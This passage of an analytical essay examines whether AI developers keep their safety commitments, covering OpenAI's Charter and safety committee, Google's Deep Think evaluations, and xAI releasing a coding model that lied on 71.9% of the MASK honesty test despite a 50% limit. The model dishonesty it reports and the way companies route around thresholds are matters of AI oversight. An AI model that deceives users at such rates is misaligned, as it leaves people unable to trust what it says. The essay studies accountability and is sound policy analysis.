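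The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June, though by then OpenAI (2026) was saying that Altman's "five core principles" guided its work. In September Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm, in its first annual report on its mission, that it still stood by the promise, and to explain how it would carry it out. OpenAI has met the plainest requirement of California's memorandum by keeping the Charter published, but that doesn't show whether anyone at the company would consult the Charter in a crisis.

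OpenAI has since proposed a different way to address the danger of a race. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defend competition and propose shared safety standards. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The proposal is fairer to OpenAI than a promise that only it has made, and it might be easier to apply. But the limits would change as confidence in safety techniques grew, so whoever adjusted them could change the rules for the whole industry.

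### A committee that can ignore the thresholds

The attorneys general secured another commitment that has had more visible results. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or stop a release, even if OpenAI judges that its own thresholds allow the release. The nonprofit must also tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

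Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance. He said its requests for more information had held up models on many other occasions. The committee's power to ask for delays counts for more because it has been used, though outsiders don't know which models were involved or why the committee was concerned.

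Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can keep up with the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. The terms required a second within a year of the restructuring, and that deadline was about a month away.

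### Commitments that nobody needed to amend

A company can leave a commitment's wording unchanged and still not meet it. The broadest attempt to measure how often this happens is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025), which covers an older set of eight commitments that AI companies began making in 2023. It scores 16 companies against a detailed rubric, based on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

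A score of zero means that a company had published nothing that earned a point. The company may still have protected its weights, since firms have some reason to keep quiet about security. The scores are better evidence of disclosure than of conduct, and they are now out of date. Even so, if outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept a simple promise about security, they will have more trouble judging whether it has kept one that depends on what a model can do.

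Two cases involving Google and xAI are closer to the present problem. Gallagher describes both in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project criticizes the companies but also reports their replies.

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for harder problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The watchdog asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run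 further evaluations and that these had found Deep Think safe to release.

The following week, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card reporting its evaluations. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this model, which would mean people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days. This is plausible but unproven. Some of the higher score could also have come from letting the model work longer on each problem. Google may have kept its promise if it ran the extra evaluations before the launch. But nobody outside Google could check, because the dispute was over which model was running, and only Google knew that.

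xAI's commitment was much easier to check. In August 2025 it published a framework, six months late, under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's answer was that the limit did not apply, because the model was designed for coding.

This argument has some merit, because a test of whether a chatbot lies in conversation may reveal little about a tool that writes software. However, Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do. xAI also claimed the exception a week after publishing the limit, when it could have written the exemption into the limit if it had meant to exempt coding models. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49%, just inside the limit, which might show that the threshold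 was working or that the company had learned to aim for it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how a company can also fall short by amending too little. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year, but by September 2026 the text was 17 months old and, as Not For Private Gain points out, did not reflect the company's new structure. A yearly review can end with no changes, so the old text alone does not prove a breach. But OpenAI declared Astra Critical before making the update it had planned, so it had to work out the safeguards when it already had the model. A rule against changing the framework would have made this problem worse.

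### Whose consent was needed

| Commitment | Who could amend it | Whose consent was needed | Who outside could object | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI clause | Microsoft and OpenAI together | Each needed the other's | Nobody with an obvious right to | They replaced it with fixed dates |
| OpenAI Charter | OpenAI, unless the memorandum fixed the text | Unclear | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | It was still online in June 2026, but the new principles omit its promise about rivals |
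| California's memorandum | OpenAI's nonprofit and the attorney general together | Each needs the other's | The attorney general is a party and can sue | It remains in force |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic | Nobody's outside the company | Critics | Anthropic dropped it |
| Google's framework | Google | Nobody's outside the company | Critics, and the attorney general if SB 53 covers it | Google first relied on old evaluations, then said it had done more |
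| xAI's honesty limit | xAI | Nobody's outside the company | Critics | xAI said it did not cover a coding model |

Google and xAI got the answers they wanted without amending anything, so a rule against amendments would not have stopped them. Anthropic needed an amendment because it could no longer see a way to keep its promise as written. Microsoft and OpenAI had already handed the judgement to outsiders and could no longer make it themselves, so they changed their contract instead.

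The xAI case suggests that when one way of avoiding a commitment is closed, another gets used. The 71.9% figure was clearly above the 50% limit, so the argument shifted to whether the limit applied. If an outside expert had ruled on that too, xAI could still have changed the limit. Six cases can't establish a general rule, and the AGI clause also had commercial problems. But the cases give reason to doubt that a commitment can be made binding by restricting only the developer's power to judge the threshold or only its power to amend the commitment.

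Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps its more demanding promises out of the document that the law enforces. Gallagher describes how, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. The framework defined tiers of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. That promise was in its voluntary policy, so SB 53's requirement to justify changes would not have applied to it.

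Requiring consent helps most when the party who must give it would lose something if the commitment were dropped. Microsoft could protect its own revenue, but it had no reason to refuse consent to protect humanity's interest in who controlled AGI. An attorney general at least has a legal duty to the public. California's memorandum gives its attorney general a consent role over OpenAI's structure and some advance notice of changes to the safety committee, but it doesn't cover the company's thresholds.

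If OpenAI agreed, which the memorandum requires for any addition, California could extend that protection by requiring 21 days' notice of changes to the Charter and the Preparedness Framework. The attorney general would then have three weeks to object before a weaker threshold took effect, with help from experts paid for by OpenAI's nonprofit, though he could not veto it. Under SB 53, the public may learn of a weaker threshold as late as 30 days after it takes effect.
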